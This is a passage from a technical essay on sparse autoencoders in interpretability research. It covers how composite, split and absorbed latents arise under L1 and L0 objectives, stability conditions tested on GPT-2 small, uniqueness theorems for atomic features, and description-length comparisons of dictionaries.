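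The same calculation applies to larger combinations. Once "A and B" has a latent, adding one for "A, B and E" lowers the loss by $2\lambda a(\sqrt{2} + 1 - \sqrt{3}) - \lambda^2$ on each input with all three features. At $\lambda = 0.1$ this is about 0.126, slightly more than the reduction from the first merger. But the triple is rarer than the pair, so it normally gets a latent only in a wider dictionary.

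Feature splitting occurs when one latent in a narrow dictionary corresponds to several more specific latents in a wider one. Bricken and colleagues found a latent for "the" in mathematical prose in a dictionary of 512 latents. Their dictionary of 16,384 latents had one for "the" in complex analysis and another for "the" in topology and abstract algebra. They suggested that the network's own features might be at least this specific. On Till's account, the network may only have features for "the", for mathematics and for each subject, and the latent splits because the wider dictionary has room for rarer combinations of these features. If the combinations cover nearly every use of "the", a latent for the word itself is no longer worth including.

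A narrow dictionary with few composites can still have latents that mix in parts of other features. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Feature Hedging*, trained autoencoders with a single latent on data with two orthogonal features. When the features were independent, the latent matched the more common one exactly, and the constant offset included a little of the other. In another run, the second feature occurred only alongside the first, on a fifth of those inputs. The latent then pointed mostly along the first feature, with a component along the second about a quarter as large.

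Mixing of this kind lowers the reconstruction error because a latent that includes some of the missing feature is closer to the average input on which it is active. The benefit does not come from using fewer active latents. The team measured mixing in autoencoders of 128 to 65,536 latents trained on Gemma 2 2B. They found it in every autoencoder, but it was much stronger in those with 4,096 latents or fewer. A narrow dictionary may therefore have latents that mainly represent single features but also include small amounts of correlated features that have no latent of their own.

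### The optimum when width is unlimited

With enough latents, the dictionary can include C without giving up the pair. Dorrell works out that if the number of latents is unlimited, the L1 objective favours activating only one direction per input. Whenever an input activates two latents with different directions, a single latent along their combined contribution would have a lower L1, just as a composite does for A and B.

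The optimal dictionary then has one latent for each ray of data. A ray is a half-line that starts at the constant offset $b$, and all the inputs on it can share a latent because they differ only in magnitude. If A and B are each on or off and $b$ is zero, the three rays are A alone, B alone, and A with B. Twenty such features that occur in every combination would give just over a million rays. If magnitudes vary independently, almost every input has its own ray, so the optimal dictionary is close to the structureless one that Gao and colleagues described.

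Dorrell also gives a test for when a dictionary has reached this limit. Another latent cannot lower the loss if

$$\max_i \|x_i - \hat{x}_i\| \le \lambda$$

This comes from the slot calculation. If an input has a residual of length $e$, a new latent for that input alone saves $(e - \lambda)^2$ on it, just as a latent for C saved $(c - \lambda)^2$. When $e$ is at most $\lambda$, the best magnitude for the new latent is zero. Dorrell proves that a locally optimal solution that passes the test is the best possible at any width.

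A dictionary fails the test if two latents with distinct directions are active on the same input. At an optimum, the L1 penalty leaves a residual with a component of exactly $\lambda$ along each active latent's direction. The residual can have length $\lambda$ when one latent is active, but its length is at least $\sqrt{2}\,\lambda$ with two orthogonal latents and at least about $7\lambda$ with fifty. Typical dictionaries activate dozens of latents per token, so their residuals are far longer than the limit of $\lambda$.

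The number of latents needed at the limit depends on $\lambda$ and the offset $b$. Inputs within a distance $\lambda$ of $b$ need no latent, because shrinkage would reduce their magnitude to zero. For very small $\lambda$, the best offset is the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to the data. Dorrell trained a dictionary of 30 latents on two-dimensional data in the shape of a cross, and only four were ever active. The geometric median was at the centre of the cross, from which four rays cover all the data. Almost any other offset would have required far more rays.

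Data along a single line needs at most two latents, one for each side of the median. If more than half of the inputs are at one end, the median is at that end and one latent is enough. This may explain a pattern other researchers found in Gemma 2 autoencoders, where some latents are active on 10% to 50% of tokens and come in pairs with opposite directions.

### Why a feature cannot stay beside one it implies

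Dorrell's condition on pairs of latents applies at any width. Suppose a dictionary has a latent P for "dog" and a latent Q for "labrador", with an angle $\theta$ between their directions, and Q is active only when P is. Two steps can lower the loss without adding any latents.

Tilt Q's direction slightly towards P's, by adding a small amount $\varepsilon$ of it. Then, wherever Q is active at magnitude $z_Q$, reduce P's magnitude by $\varepsilon z_Q$. The reconstruction stays the same, because Q now supplies what P no longer does. P's share of L1 falls by $\varepsilon z_Q$. Q's direction has become longer by about $\varepsilon\cos\theta$, and restoring it to length one raises Q's magnitude in proportion, which adds $\varepsilon z_Q\cos\theta$. The net saving is

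$$\varepsilon z_Q\,(1 - \cos\theta)$$

This is positive unless the two directions are identical. A dictionary with a plain "dog" latent and a plain "labrador" latent is therefore never optimal, even when the directions are orthogonal and the network represents both.

For most pairs, there are inputs on which Q is active without P. P's magnitude would have to go below zero on those inputs, which the encoder does not allow. Raising P's magnitude slightly on every input and subtracting the excess through the offset would avoid negative values, but the extra activity costs L1. Comparing that cost with the saving gives the condition for the pair to be stable:

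$$\max_{z_P = 0} z_Q \;\ge\; (1 - \cos\theta)\,\mathbb{E}[z_Q]$$

In words, Q must at some point reach a certain fraction of its own average while P is inactive. If their directions point partly the same way, the two latents must also sometimes be inactive together. This pairwise condition is a special case of Dorrell's full condition, which covers all the latents jointly.

Absorption occurs when the tilting continues until P's magnitude on labradors reaches zero, which leaves P active only on dogs of other breeds. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, had already proved that this lowers the loss for a simple hierarchy, and their four-latent toy autoencoder learned this arrangement. They found the same pattern in a Gemma Scope autoencoder, where the latent for words starting with S does not activate on the word "short" and a latent for "short" supplies the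 starts-with-S direction instead.

Splitting is another way to reach a stable dictionary. The "dog" latent disappears, and each breed has its own latent that contains the "dog" direction. Latents that are never active together easily satisfy the condition, as long as their directions are orthogonal and some inputs activate none of them. Dorrell describes absorption as a form of splitting in which one of the categories is "none of the others".

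A related condition applies to features without a latent. If "dog" has a latent and "labrador" does not, the optimal "dog" direction tilts towards "labrador", even if the two features are orthogonal. The single-latent experiments in *Feature Hedging* showed this mixing. Dorrell's condition becomes looser as $\lambda$ rises, and in those experiments a stronger L1 penalty removed the mixing when the features were only correlated, but not when one feature implied the other.

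The pairwise condition is much less informative about features that are strongly correlated but sometimes occur apart. If Q is active on 1% of inputs at a fairly steady magnitude, its average over all inputs is about 1% of that magnitude. A single occurrence of Q without P is then enough to pass the condition, even if the two coincide in every other case. Passing means only that no small adjustment of this kind lowers the loss. Adding a composite latent or making a larger rearrangement might still lower it.

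### A check on GPT-2 small

Dorrell tested the pairwise condition on a standard ReLU autoencoder with 24,576 latents, trained on layer 8 of GPT-2 small with text from OpenWebText. On about 65,000 tokens from the same source, 3,700 latents were active on more than 0.5% of tokens, and none of their roughly 14 million ordered pairs violated the condition. Lowering the cutoff to 0.2% increased the totals to 8,800 latents and 77 million pairs, and there were still no violations. Dorrell also sampled larger sets, of up to 100 latents, and none violated the joint version of the condition.

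These numbers come from a weak test, since a single token can be enough for a pair to pass. They still show that none of the tested latents was strictly nested inside another, as the theory predicts. The test leaves out the rarer latents, which make up well over half of the dictionary and probably include many of the most specific combinations.

The test can fail on other data. The same autoencoder had no violating pairs on English Wikipedia, but it had some on French and German Wikipedia and on code. One latent responds to foreign words in English text, such as "résumé". On French text, it is active so widely that it is on whenever some ordinary grammar latents are, including one for "as" and "like". On English web text, those grammar latents are almost always active without it.

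Dorrell also applied the layer-8 autoencoder to other layers, using the same tokens, and found 146 violating pairs at layer 4, 22 at layer 6, none at layers 7 and 9, and three at layer 10. Violations thus tend to appear when the data differs from what the dictionary was trained on, so checking for them is a useful test for a mismatch and takes little compute. The results also support the idea that training had removed nested pairs on the original data, because the same latents can become nested at other layers.

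### How close a one-layer encoder can get

Dorrell's results apply to an idealised problem in which every input receives the best possible magnitudes. A standard autoencoder must compute each magnitude with one weighted sum and one ReLU, which makes the one-latent-per-ray solution hard to reach.

If a latent for "A and B" is active along $v_A + v_B$ at any large magnitude, its weighted sum must increase in that direction, so the sum must also increase along $v_A$ or $v_B$. The latent will therefore become active on at least one of the features alone, once that feature is strong enough. A threshold can keep the latent inactive on single features when magnitudes are fixed, but not when they can grow without limit.

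A commenter suggested that infinite width would allow perfect reconstruction and perfect sparsity. Till replied that, with a single hidden layer, latents would also activate for nearby directions unless all inputs had equal magnitude.

Experiments by Michaud and colleagues fit this well. They trained autoencoders on points from a circle of fixed radius, and the loss kept falling as they added latents, up to dozens, each covering a smaller arc. When they let the radius vary between 0.5 and 2, for circles and higher-dimensional spheres, the improvement stopped at about two latents per dimension. ReLU and JumpReLU autoencoders both behaved this way.

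This weakens Till's suggestion that extra width would go to the same two features in ever finer proportions, because independent magnitudes also vary in overall strength. Such tiling could be very wasteful if it happened. In one of the team's simulations, one common feature kept benefiting from more latents and took up so many that a dictionary of 100 million latents represented only 3 million features.

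Michaud and colleagues leave open whether real autoencoders behave like this. Fine tiling should produce latents whose directions are nearly parallel, and they found few of these in the Gemma Scope autoencoders they examined. In some of these autoencoders, 10 to 100 latents had a neighbour with a cosine similarity above 0.97, but in the one they studied more closely, every such neighbour was a latent that never activated. An autoencoder trained on the image model Inception-v1 had many more close neighbours, but these may be duplicates, which an L1 penalty does little to discourage.

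## When the factored dictionary is the sparser one

A composite latent reduces the number of active latents because it replaces two factored latents with one. This holds for every input in the coloured-shapes example, because each has exactly one colour and one shape. *Activation space interpretability may be doomed*, a post from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, makes the same assumption in its own coloured-shapes example, and argues that adjusting the sparsity penalty would probably not stop an autoencoder from learning the combinations.

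Many properties of text can have several values at once. A paragraph can be about tax, divorce and Portugal, and also be formal, impatient and ironic. This paragraph has six features but nine topic-tone pairs, so a dictionary of pairs may need more active latents than a factored one.

### Several values active at once

Lucius Bushnaq, who co-wrote the post, gave such a counterexample in reply to a reader. It has two sets of nine features, with an average of three active in each. The factored dictionary has 18 latents and an L0 of 6. A dictionary with a latent for each of the 81 pairs has an L0 of 9, so a well-tuned autoencoder should learn the factored one. Bushnaq cautions that the sparsest dictionary need not be the one the model uses, since the 81 combinations might suit its later computations better.

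If $r$ values of one property and $s$ values of the other are active, the factored dictionary uses $r + s$ latents. The dictionary of pairs uses $rs$ if every pair that is present activates its latent. The difference is

$$rs - (r + s) = (r-1)(s-1) - 1$$

The composite dictionary uses fewer latents only when $r$ or $s$ is 1, and then it uses exactly one fewer. With one colour and one shape, it needs one latent instead of two, and with one colour and five shapes, it needs five instead of six. The two dictionaries tie when $r = s = 2$, and the factored dictionary uses fewer latents in every other case.

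When composite latents combine three properties, the number of active latents is the product of three numbers for the composite dictionary and their sum for the factored one. The composite dictionary is still sparser at 2, 2 and 1, with four active latents instead of five, but at 2, 2 and 2 it has eight and the factored dictionary has six.

### How many pairs the reconstruction needs

The figure of nine assumes that every pair present activates its latent, but fewer latents are enough for exact reconstruction. If the activation is the sum of six orthogonal unit vectors for red, green, blue, circle, square and triangle, the latents for "red circle", "green square" and "blue triangle" add up to exactly that vector. So do the latents for any other one-to-one pairing of these colors and shapes. An encoder that can choose which pairs to activate therefore needs only three composite latents, compared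 with six latents in the factored dictionary.

With unequal magnitudes, finding the pairs becomes a transportation problem, the classical question of how to ship goods from factories to customers. Each colour's magnitude is a supply, and each shape's magnitude is a demand. A table of colours by shapes records how much each composite contributes to its colour and its shape. *Combinatorics and Geometry of Transportation Polytopes* (De Loera and Kim, 2013) surveys such tables. A table without negative entries exists if and only if total supply equals total demand.

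In this example, both sides add up to 12:

| | Circle (6) | Square (3) | Triangle (3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red (7) | 6 | 1 | 0 |
| Green (4) | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Blue (1) | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Five composites are active, and no table with these totals has fewer nonzero entries. Suppose we draw a line between a colour and a shape whenever their composite is active. If the lines form a loop, we can alternately add and subtract the same amount around it until one entry reaches zero, which leaves one fewer latent active. A graph without loops that has $r + s$ features in $c$ connected groups has $r + s - c$ lines. Within each group, the colours and the shapes must have equal totals.

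Reconstructing the input therefore takes a minimum of $r + s - c$ composites, where $c$ is the largest number of groups that balance separately. When all six magnitudes are equal, each colour balances a shape, so $c = 3$ and three composites are enough. In the table above, no smaller group balances, so $c = 1$ and the reconstruction needs five. In both cases, well-chosen composites use fewer latents than the factored dictionary's six.

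All this depends on total colour equalling total shape. A composite with equal parts of colour and shape always adds as much of one as of the other, so no selection of pairs can reconstruct an input with more total colour than shape. (If the ratio of colour to shape is always the same, the composite directions can include it.) The totals would match if the network built its vector object by object, adding one colour and one shape at equal strength for each, but they almost never match if the magnitudes vary independently.

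The encoder then also needs single-feature latents to supply the difference. In the transportation table, the surplus colour goes into an extra "no shape" column, and the usual number of active latents rises to $r + s$. The factored dictionary has the same number, so the two are equally sparse, as they were for a single pair with independent magnitudes.

| Three colours and three shapes | Every pair active | Fewest latents | Factored |
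|---|---|---|---|
| Equal magnitudes | 9 | 3 | 6 |
| Unequal magnitudes, equal totals | 9 | up to 5 | 6 |
| Independent magnitudes | not exact | usually 6, including single-feature latents | 6 |

Bushnaq specified only an average of three active features per set, which makes the pairs look better than they are. If each of the 18 features is independently present a third of the time at magnitude 1, the two sets have the same number of active features on only about 20% of inputs. The 81 pairs cannot reconstruct the vector exactly on the other 80%.

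When there are always exactly three of each, the result depends on the encoder. A standard one-layer encoder can compute

$$\tfrac{\sqrt{2}}{3}\,\text{ReLU}(\text{red} + \text{circle} - 1)$$

for the "red circle" latent, and likewise for every other pair. This activates all nine pairs at a third of the strength they would need in a one-to-one pairing, and the reconstruction is exact. To activate only three, a single set of weights would have to produce a valid pairing for each of the 7,056 possible inputs. Inhibitory weights can manage this for two colours and two shapes, but it looks very hard for larger sets. Bushnaq's count of nine is therefore the more realistic one for a standard autoencoder, while an encoder that searched for the sparsest code on each input could get down to three.

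The factored dictionary is sparser only in L0. If the colours and the shapes each have a total magnitude of $T$, the factored L1 is $2T$. A composite that contributes $t$ to both of its features has magnitude $\sqrt{2}\,t$, so the composite L1 is $\sqrt{2}\,T$ for every valid selection of pairs. In Bushnaq's example with exactly three colours and three shapes, the L1 is 6 for the factored dictionary and about 4.24 for the composites, even when nine composites are active. An L1 penalty is therefore still 29% lower for the composites, while an L0 penalty or a TopK limit of six favours the factored dictionary over nine active pairs.

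### A theorem about every exact dictionary

So far the only alternative to the factored dictionary has been a dictionary of pairs. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, prove a result about all dictionaries that reconstruct a network's activations exactly. They assume that the network builds every vector from a fixed list of $M$ features, which they call atomic, with at most $K$ present on any input:

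$$f(x) = A\,z(x)$$

The columns of $A$ are the features' directions, and $z(x)$ contains their nonnegative magnitudes. A competing dictionary $B$ has $m$ latents, at most $k$ of them active, and reconstructs the same vectors as $f(x) = B\,u(x)$ for every input, where $u(x)$ contains the latents' strengths.

The theorem needs both dictionaries to be well-behaved. For $B$, this means that some constant $\gamma > 0$ satisfies

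$$\|Bv\|_2 \ge \gamma\,\|v\|_2$$

for every list of strengths $v$ with at most $2k$ nonzero entries. No $2k$ of the directions can then be linearly dependent, which is to say that none of them is a weighted sum of the others. As a result, two different codes with $k$ active latents can never produce the same vector. If they did, their difference would be a list with at most $2k$ nonzero entries for which $Bv = 0$.

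The other condition, richness, is about the data. For every set of $K$ atomic features, there must be inputs that contain only features from that set. The feature magnitudes must vary enough that no finite number of lower-dimensional subspaces can contain all of these inputs. For $K = 2$, every pair of features must occur without any others, in infinitely many proportions.

Under these conditions,

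$$k \ge K, \qquad\text{and}\qquad k \ge 2K \ \text{ if } \ m < M$$

An exact dictionary needs at least as many active latents as there are atomic features, and any dictionary smaller than the atomic one needs at least twice as many on some input. An exact dictionary that matches the atomic one in both size and number of active latents is the same dictionary with its latents reordered.

The first inequality has a short proof. A dictionary of finite width has finitely many sets of $k$ latents, and each set can only reconstruct vectors in a subspace of at most $k$ dimensions. If $k$ is less than $K$, no finite number of these subspaces can contain all the combinations of $K$ freely varying magnitudes, just as no finite number of lines can cover a plane.

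To prove the second inequality, Peng and colleagues link each atomic feature to the latents that $B$ needs to reconstruct its direction. If $k$ is less than $2K$, any $K$ features together link to fewer than $2K$ latents. Any group of up to $2K$ features links to at least as many latents as it has features, because the features' directions are independent. They prove from these two facts that every feature can be assigned its own latent, so $B$ has at least $M$ latents.

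For most dictionaries the cost of shrinking is much higher than a factor of two. Peng and colleagues also show that for almost every choice of atomic directions in $d$ dimensions, an exact dictionary with $m > d$ latents needs

$$k \ge 1 + (d-1)\,\frac{M - m}{M}$$

In a space of 3,072 dimensions, removing a tenth of the latents would therefore mean having more than 300 active on some input.

Hillar and Sommer (2011), in *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?*, had already proved the uniqueness result for any competing dictionary of the same size and sparsity. Their proof requires only the original dictionary to have independent directions, which they call the spark condition. The new theorem adds the comparison with dictionaries of other sizes and sparsities.

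This argument is weaker against composites that an autoencoder adds to a factored dictionary, partly because $K$ and $k$ are maximums, whereas training usually penalises an average. The data can still be rich if two features nearly always occur in the same proportion and only occasionally in others. Adding a composite for the usual proportion then lowers average L0 without changing the maximum.

The other reason is that the definition of a well-behaved dictionary excludes most composites. In the three-latent split, the direction for "A and B" is a weighted sum of the directions for A and B, so the three are linearly dependent. The dictionary of colour-shape pairs has the same problem once two latents can be active, since "red circle" plus "green square" equals "red square" plus "green circle". This equality also gave the encoder a choice of pairings in Bushnaq's example. The usual training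 objectives don't prevent an autoencoder from learning dependent directions. The inequality $k \ge K$ still applies to such dictionaries, because its proof assumes only that $B$ has finite width.

### The word "sidewalktree"

Peng and colleagues explain the pressure towards atomic features with an invented word. Someone who looks out of the window every day at a tree by a sidewalk might call the scene a "sidewalktree". The vocabulary then needs one word instead of two, and so does each description of the scene. But describing a tree on its own would take two words, "sidewalktree" and "nosidewalk". The vocabulary would be no smaller than one with "tree" and "sidewalk", and the description of a lone tree would be longer.

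The example is meant as an intuition, and it is weaker when sparsity is measured by average L0. If the tree and the sidewalk occur together on a share $p$ of days and the tree alone on a share $q$, the ordinary words have an average L0 of $2p + q$ and the invented ones $p + 2q$, so the invented words are sparser whenever $p$ is greater than $q$. A vocabulary of "tree" and "sidewalktree", which is the arrangement that feature absorption produces, would be sparser still, with one word on every day.

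Neither alternative can describe a sidewalk without a tree unless a word can have a negative strength, so both need a third word. With "tree", "sidewalk" and "sidewalktree", every scene again takes one word, as in the three-latent split, but only if the tree and the sidewalk are equally prominent whenever they occur together.

### Why the coloured shapes escape the theorem

For three colours and three shapes, $M = 6$ and $K = 2$. The composite dictionary has nine latents and reconstructs every input with $k = 1$. This does not contradict the theorem, because the data is not rich. No input is both red and green, so many pairs of features never occur. When two features do occur together, they are always in the same proportions, so all red triangles lie on a single line.

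An earlier theorem, from *On the uniqueness and stability of dictionaries for sparse representation* (Garfinkle and Hillar, 2016), helps show which reason matters more. It guarantees uniqueness even when some combinations of features never occur, as long as every feature belongs to the same number of the combinations that do occur, and the combinations containing a given feature share only that feature. Colour-shape pairs meet both requirements. For example, "red circle", "red square" and "red triangle" share only red.

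For the three-by-three grid, their theorem requires 16 inputs for each of the nine pairs, all with different proportions of colour to shape. With those 144 inputs, the factored dictionary is the only six-latent dictionary that can reconstruct the data exactly with two latents active at a time. If the data are noisy, the recovered directions have an error proportional to the noise. The lack of inputs with two colours is therefore not a problem at this size, but tied magnitudes are, because they give each pair only one proportion.

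The guarantee weakens for wider dictionaries. Garfinkle and Hillar's bound ensures that at least four of the six original directions are present with seven latents, two with eight, and none with nine. For the grid, the bound probably underestimates the number, because the "red" direction helps reconstruct red circles, red squares and red triangles, and a dictionary without it would need a separate replacement for each.

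In the toy model of Anders and colleagues, the sparse autoencoder learned composite features instead of the original ones, even though the magnitudes were independent. These theorems don't apply to that model because its four features share two dimensions. Any three directions in a plane are linearly dependent, so even the original dictionary is not well-behaved.

### What protects factored latents in the data

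The data favour the factored dictionary when features also occur separately, when several values of a property are active at once, and when magnitudes vary independently. The last two conditions mainly remove the L0 advantage of composites, but an L1 penalty can still favour composites. Whether features occur separately also matters under L1.

Peng and colleagues make this a condition of their separate results on what trained dictionaries recover. Whenever one feature is present, every other feature must be absent with at least some fixed probability. Dorrell derives a condition for L1 with orthogonal latents. Suppose that every feature is the only one active on at least one input, and that some input has none. One latent per feature then passes the test for stable pairs and larger sets of latents if, for every feature $k$,

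$$\sum_{j \ne k} \frac{\mathbb{E}[z_j]}{z_j^{\text{alone}}} \le 1$$

where $z_j^{\text{alone}}$ is the magnitude of feature $j$ when it occurs by itself. If magnitudes are fairly steady, each term is just the frequency of a feature. The condition then requires the other features to add up to at most one active feature per input on average. Activations that need dozens of latents per token are far from this. However, the condition is sufficient without being necessary, so these features may be stable for another reason.

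One such reason is that the other features still reach the extremes of their ranges while any given feature is off. Independent features do this no matter how many are active at once, and even strongly correlated features can if a few inputs break the correlation. Dorrell trained two-latent dictionaries on data with two features, varying the angle between the features and whether the data met the stability condition. The latents meaningfully mixed the features only where the condition predicted they would.

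Orthogonal latents for a property that every input has, such as colour, are unstable under L1, because the constant offset can supply what the colours have in common. For three equally common colours at magnitude 1, setting the offset to the average colour lowers the L1 for colour from 1 to 0.82. The dictionary can still have one latent per colour, but each latent now points from the average to its colour, and the directions are 120 degrees apart instead of 90. The stability condition then holds exactly. When only one colour can be present at a time and at least half of all inputs have none, colour latents meet the condition whatever the angles between them.

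Some evidence suggests that larger and more varied data helps in practice. A commenter on *Sparse autoencoders find composed features* pointed to an earlier toy experiment by Lee Sharkey and colleagues. It had many more features and dimensions, and some settings reconstructed the original data perfectly. One of the post's authors wondered whether a few features that almost always occur together would still cause trouble there, since most of the experiment's measures were averages over all features and could hide such cases.

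## Adding the cost of the dictionary: description length

The usual training objectives don't penalize the extra latents in a composite dictionary. One way to penalize them is to count the bits in the shortest message that conveys a set of activations to some agreed accuracy. If the receiver doesn't have the dictionary, the message must include it, so a wider dictionary shortens the message only if it saves more bits on the activations than its extra latents add.

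### Sending the dictionary before the data

Minimum description length is the principle that the best model of some data is the one that gives the shortest complete description of it. Jorma Rissanen proposed it in 1978. In its early form, the description is a two-part code that first specifies the model and then uses the model to specify the data. A more complex model usually takes longer to specify but shortens the description of the data, so the total tends to be shortest for a model that captures some of the structure in the data without memorising all of it.

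Both lengths are calculated from probabilities. In an efficient code, an outcome of probability $p$ takes about $-\log_2 p$ bits, so common outcomes have short descriptions. Naming one latent out of $D$ equally likely ones takes $\log_2 D$ bits, which is about 10 bits for a thousand latents and 20 for a million.

Zemel and Hinton (1993), in *Developing Population Codes by Minimizing Description Length*, trained an autoencoder to produce codes with short descriptions. Its hidden units learned to form a bump of activity with a standard shape, so the sender only has to give the position of the bump's centre. Many units in such a bump are active at once, so a code can have a short description without being sparse. *Deep AutoRegressive Networks* (2013) also trains autoencoders to minimise an expected description length.

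Ramírez and Sapiro (2011), in *An MDL framework for sparse coding and dictionary learning*, applied the principle to sparse dictionaries, in their case for small patches of images. Their message has three parts:

$$L = L(\text{errors}) + L(\text{codes}) + L(\text{dictionary})$$

For each patch, the code gives the number of active entries, then their positions, and then their signs and magnitudes. People normally choose a dictionary's sparsity and width by hand. Ramírez and Sapiro wanted to choose both by minimizing the total length. Under this rule, a new direction is worth adding only if it shortens the rest of the message by more than the length needed to describe the direction.

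The number of bits needed to send a direction depends on how precisely the sender has to specify it. With $N$ data samples, the sender uses a step of $1/\sqrt{N}$, so each entry of a direction takes roughly $\tfrac12\log_2 N$ bits, and four times as much data adds one bit per entry. In GPT-2 small, where activation vectors have 768 numbers, a direction takes about 7,700 bits with a million tokens and about 11,500 with a billion. The bits saved by a useful latent grow in proportion to the data, so at a fixed width the dictionary becomes a smaller share of the message as $N$ increases.

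### Features as the simplest factorisation

*Circuits Updates* (2023), a set of informal notes from Anthropic's interpretability team, proposes using description length to define what a feature is. Researchers had no satisfying definition and no good way to tell how many directions a dictionary should have. A dictionary misses features if it has too few directions and splits one feature into several if it has too many. The notes suggest solving both problems by defining features as "the simplest factorization of the activations".

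A factorisation writes the table of all activations as $A = SD$, where $S$ contains the sparse codes and $D$ here is the matrix of directions. To measure the information in each matrix, the team sorted its entries into a histogram with 100 bins, treated the histogram as a probability distribution, and added up $-\log_2 p$ over all the entries. Widening the dictionary increases the information in $D$, but it can reduce the information in $S$ by making the codes sparser.

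To test the measure, the team generated sparse vectors with a known number of features and randomly projected them into 32 dimensions. They then ran a classical dictionary-learning method, instead of a sparse autoencoder, with many combinations of dictionary size and L1 penalty, and plotted reconstruction error against total information. The dictionaries with the correct number of directions gave the best trade-off between the two, and their directions were also the closest to the true ones. As the size passed the true number, the trade-off got worse.

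Anthropic presented this as a preliminary result and expected the exact measure to change. It added that a similar bounce in real data would be significant evidence that there are real features to find. The experiment is less informative about the choice between factored and composite dictionaries. The notes don't describe any features that tend to occur together, which are the ones for which an extra composite could save more information than it adds. The bounce shows that total information can penalise surplus directions when little in the data justifies them.

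### Bits per token in GPT-2

Ayonrinde and colleagues apply the two-part code to sparse autoencoders. The sender transmits the decoder once and then a list of active latents for each token. If each magnitude takes $B$ bits, the number of bits per token is at most about

$$L_0\,(B + \log_2 D)$$

An active latent therefore takes $B$ bits for its magnitude and $\log_2 D$ bits for its index. Reducing L0 saves bits, but if doing so requires a wider dictionary, every remaining index becomes longer.

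This formula counts the bits for each latent separately and adds them up. A code that exploited patterns among the latents could often compress the list further, but Ayonrinde and colleagues also want people to be able to use the description. They require "independent additivity", meaning that someone can understand each latent separately and then combine the explanations. A powerful nonlinear decoder might need fewer bits, but its latents would probably have to be interpreted together.

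They illustrate the bound with GPT-2. One publicly available autoencoder for layer 8 has about 25,000 latents, of which 65 are active on a typical token. With 7 bits per magnitude, the code takes

$$65 \times (7 + 14.6) \approx 1{,}405 \text{ bits per token}$$

Sending the activation's 768 numbers directly, also at 7 bits each, takes 5,376 bits. The other extreme is a dictionary with one latent for every possible input. GPT-2 has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, and the autoencoder was trained on 128-token sequences, so this dictionary has $50{,}257^{128}$ latents. An index into it takes 1,999 bits, and Ayonrinde and colleagues give the total as 13,993 bits.

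That last figure is a mistake. It comes from multiplying the 1,999 bits by 7, but the formula adds the 7 bits for the magnitude, which gives about 2,006. When a reader asked about the number on the forum version, one of the authors confirmed the error and pointed out that 1,999 is still more than 1,405.

| Code | Published bits per token | Bits by the formula |
|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder with 65 of 25,000 latents active | 1,405 | 1,405 |
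| All 768 numbers | 5,376 | 5,376 |
| One latent per possible input | 13,993 | 2,006 |

The autoencoder still has the shortest code, but the one-latent code is now 43% longer instead of ten times as long. The one-latent code is also much shorter than the code that sends the activation directly, whereas in the published comparison it was longer.

Even the remaining margin of 601 bits per token may depend on the autoencoder's lower accuracy. The autoencoder explains 93% of the variance, whereas Ayonrinde and colleagues treat the other two codes as lossless and acknowledge that the comparison is somewhat unfair. Reducing the autoencoder's squared error by a factor of ten could take up to $768 \times \tfrac12\log_2 10 \approx 1{,}280$ extra bits per token, about twice the margin.

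The number of latents in this example counts every possible sequence, but a dataset of a billion tokens has at most a billion different activations. A dictionary with one latent for each activation needs only 30 bits for an index and 7 for a magnitude, or 37 bits per token. By the bound alone, this dictionary is far better than the autoencoder, even though it has only memorised the data.

The size of this dictionary rules it out. At 8 bits per entry, a direction with 768 entries takes 6,144 bits, and this dictionary uses each direction only once. The total description length is therefore about 6,180 bits per token, more than sending the activations directly. The autoencoder's 25,000 directions take 154 million bits in total, but only 0.15 bits per token when spread over a billion tokens. Ayonrinde and colleagues leave the decoder out of their calculations because its contribution per token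 becomes negligible with enough data. That is reasonable for a dictionary of fixed width, but not for one that grows with the data.

### The colour-shape grid in bits

The bound gives a simple answer for $n$ colours and $n$ shapes, with two of $2n$ latents active in the factored dictionary and one of $n^2$ in the composite one:

$$\text{factored: } 2\,(B + \log_2 2n) = 2B + 2 + 2\log_2 n$$

$$\text{composite: } B + \log_2 n^2 = B + 2\log_2 n$$

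The composite code is $B + 2$ bits shorter for every $n$. A larger grid lengthens the composite's index by as much as it lengthens the two factored indices combined. The $\log_2 D$ term alone therefore never makes the factored code shorter here, even when $n = 1{,}000$ and the composite dictionary has a million latents.

The composite code is shorter in this example because the factored code is redundant. The composite code saves $B$ bits by sending one magnitude instead of two. The second magnitude is redundant here because the two always have the same ratio, but it would carry information if they varied independently. The other 2 bits arise because each factored index selects from all $2n$ latents, although one index always refers to a colour and the other to a shape. Separate lists for colours and shapes would save those 2 bits.

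The factored dictionary becomes cheaper only when the message also has to pay for the directions. With $n = 10$, the composite dictionary has 80 more latents. At 768 dimensions and 8 bits per entry, they cost

$$80 \times 768 \times 8 = 491{,}520 \text{ bits}$$

With $B = 7$, the composite code saves 9 bits per token, so it takes about 55,000 tokens to offset the extra bits needed to describe its dictionary. For fewer tokens, the factored dictionary gives the shorter total message.

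| Values per property, $n$ | Extra latents | Cost of their directions | Tokens needed to repay it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 18,432 bits | about 2,000 |
| 10 | 80 | 491,520 bits | about 55,000 |
| 100 | 9,800 | 60 million bits | 6.7 million |
| 1,000 | 998,000 | 6.1 billion bits | 680 million |

In large grids, the composite dictionary gives a shorter total description than the factored one once there are about 680 tokens for each colour-shape pair. If the features are only on or off, the sender doesn't need to send magnitudes, and the composite code saves only 2 bits per token. For $n = 10$, the number of tokens needed rises to about 246,000 in total.

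More properties increase both the saving and the cost. With $m$ properties of $n$ values each, the composite code is shorter by

$$(m-1)B + m\log_2 m$$

bits per token. Four properties of ten values give a saving of 29 bits, but the composite dictionary needs 9,960 extra latents, so it takes 2.1 million tokens to pay for them. Counting the dictionary therefore gives the factored one a real advantage, but only up to a certain amount of data. If the same combinations keep occurring, the composite dictionary eventually wins.

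### One more latent in a large dictionary

A real autoencoder can also keep its latents for features A and B and add a composite latent for the pair. In the GPT-2 example, the composite adds to the description length in two ways, and the two amounts change differently as the dataset grows.

Storing the composite's direction adds 6,144 bits to the description length. Whenever A and B occur together, the composite replaces two active latents with one and saves $7 + 14.6 = 21.6$ bits, so the savings offset the added bits after about 280 joint occurrences. How often the pair occurs doesn't matter in the long run, because even a very rare pair will reach 280 occurrences in a large enough dataset.

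The second cost is a slightly longer index for every other latent. Increasing $D$ from 25,000 to 25,001 adds

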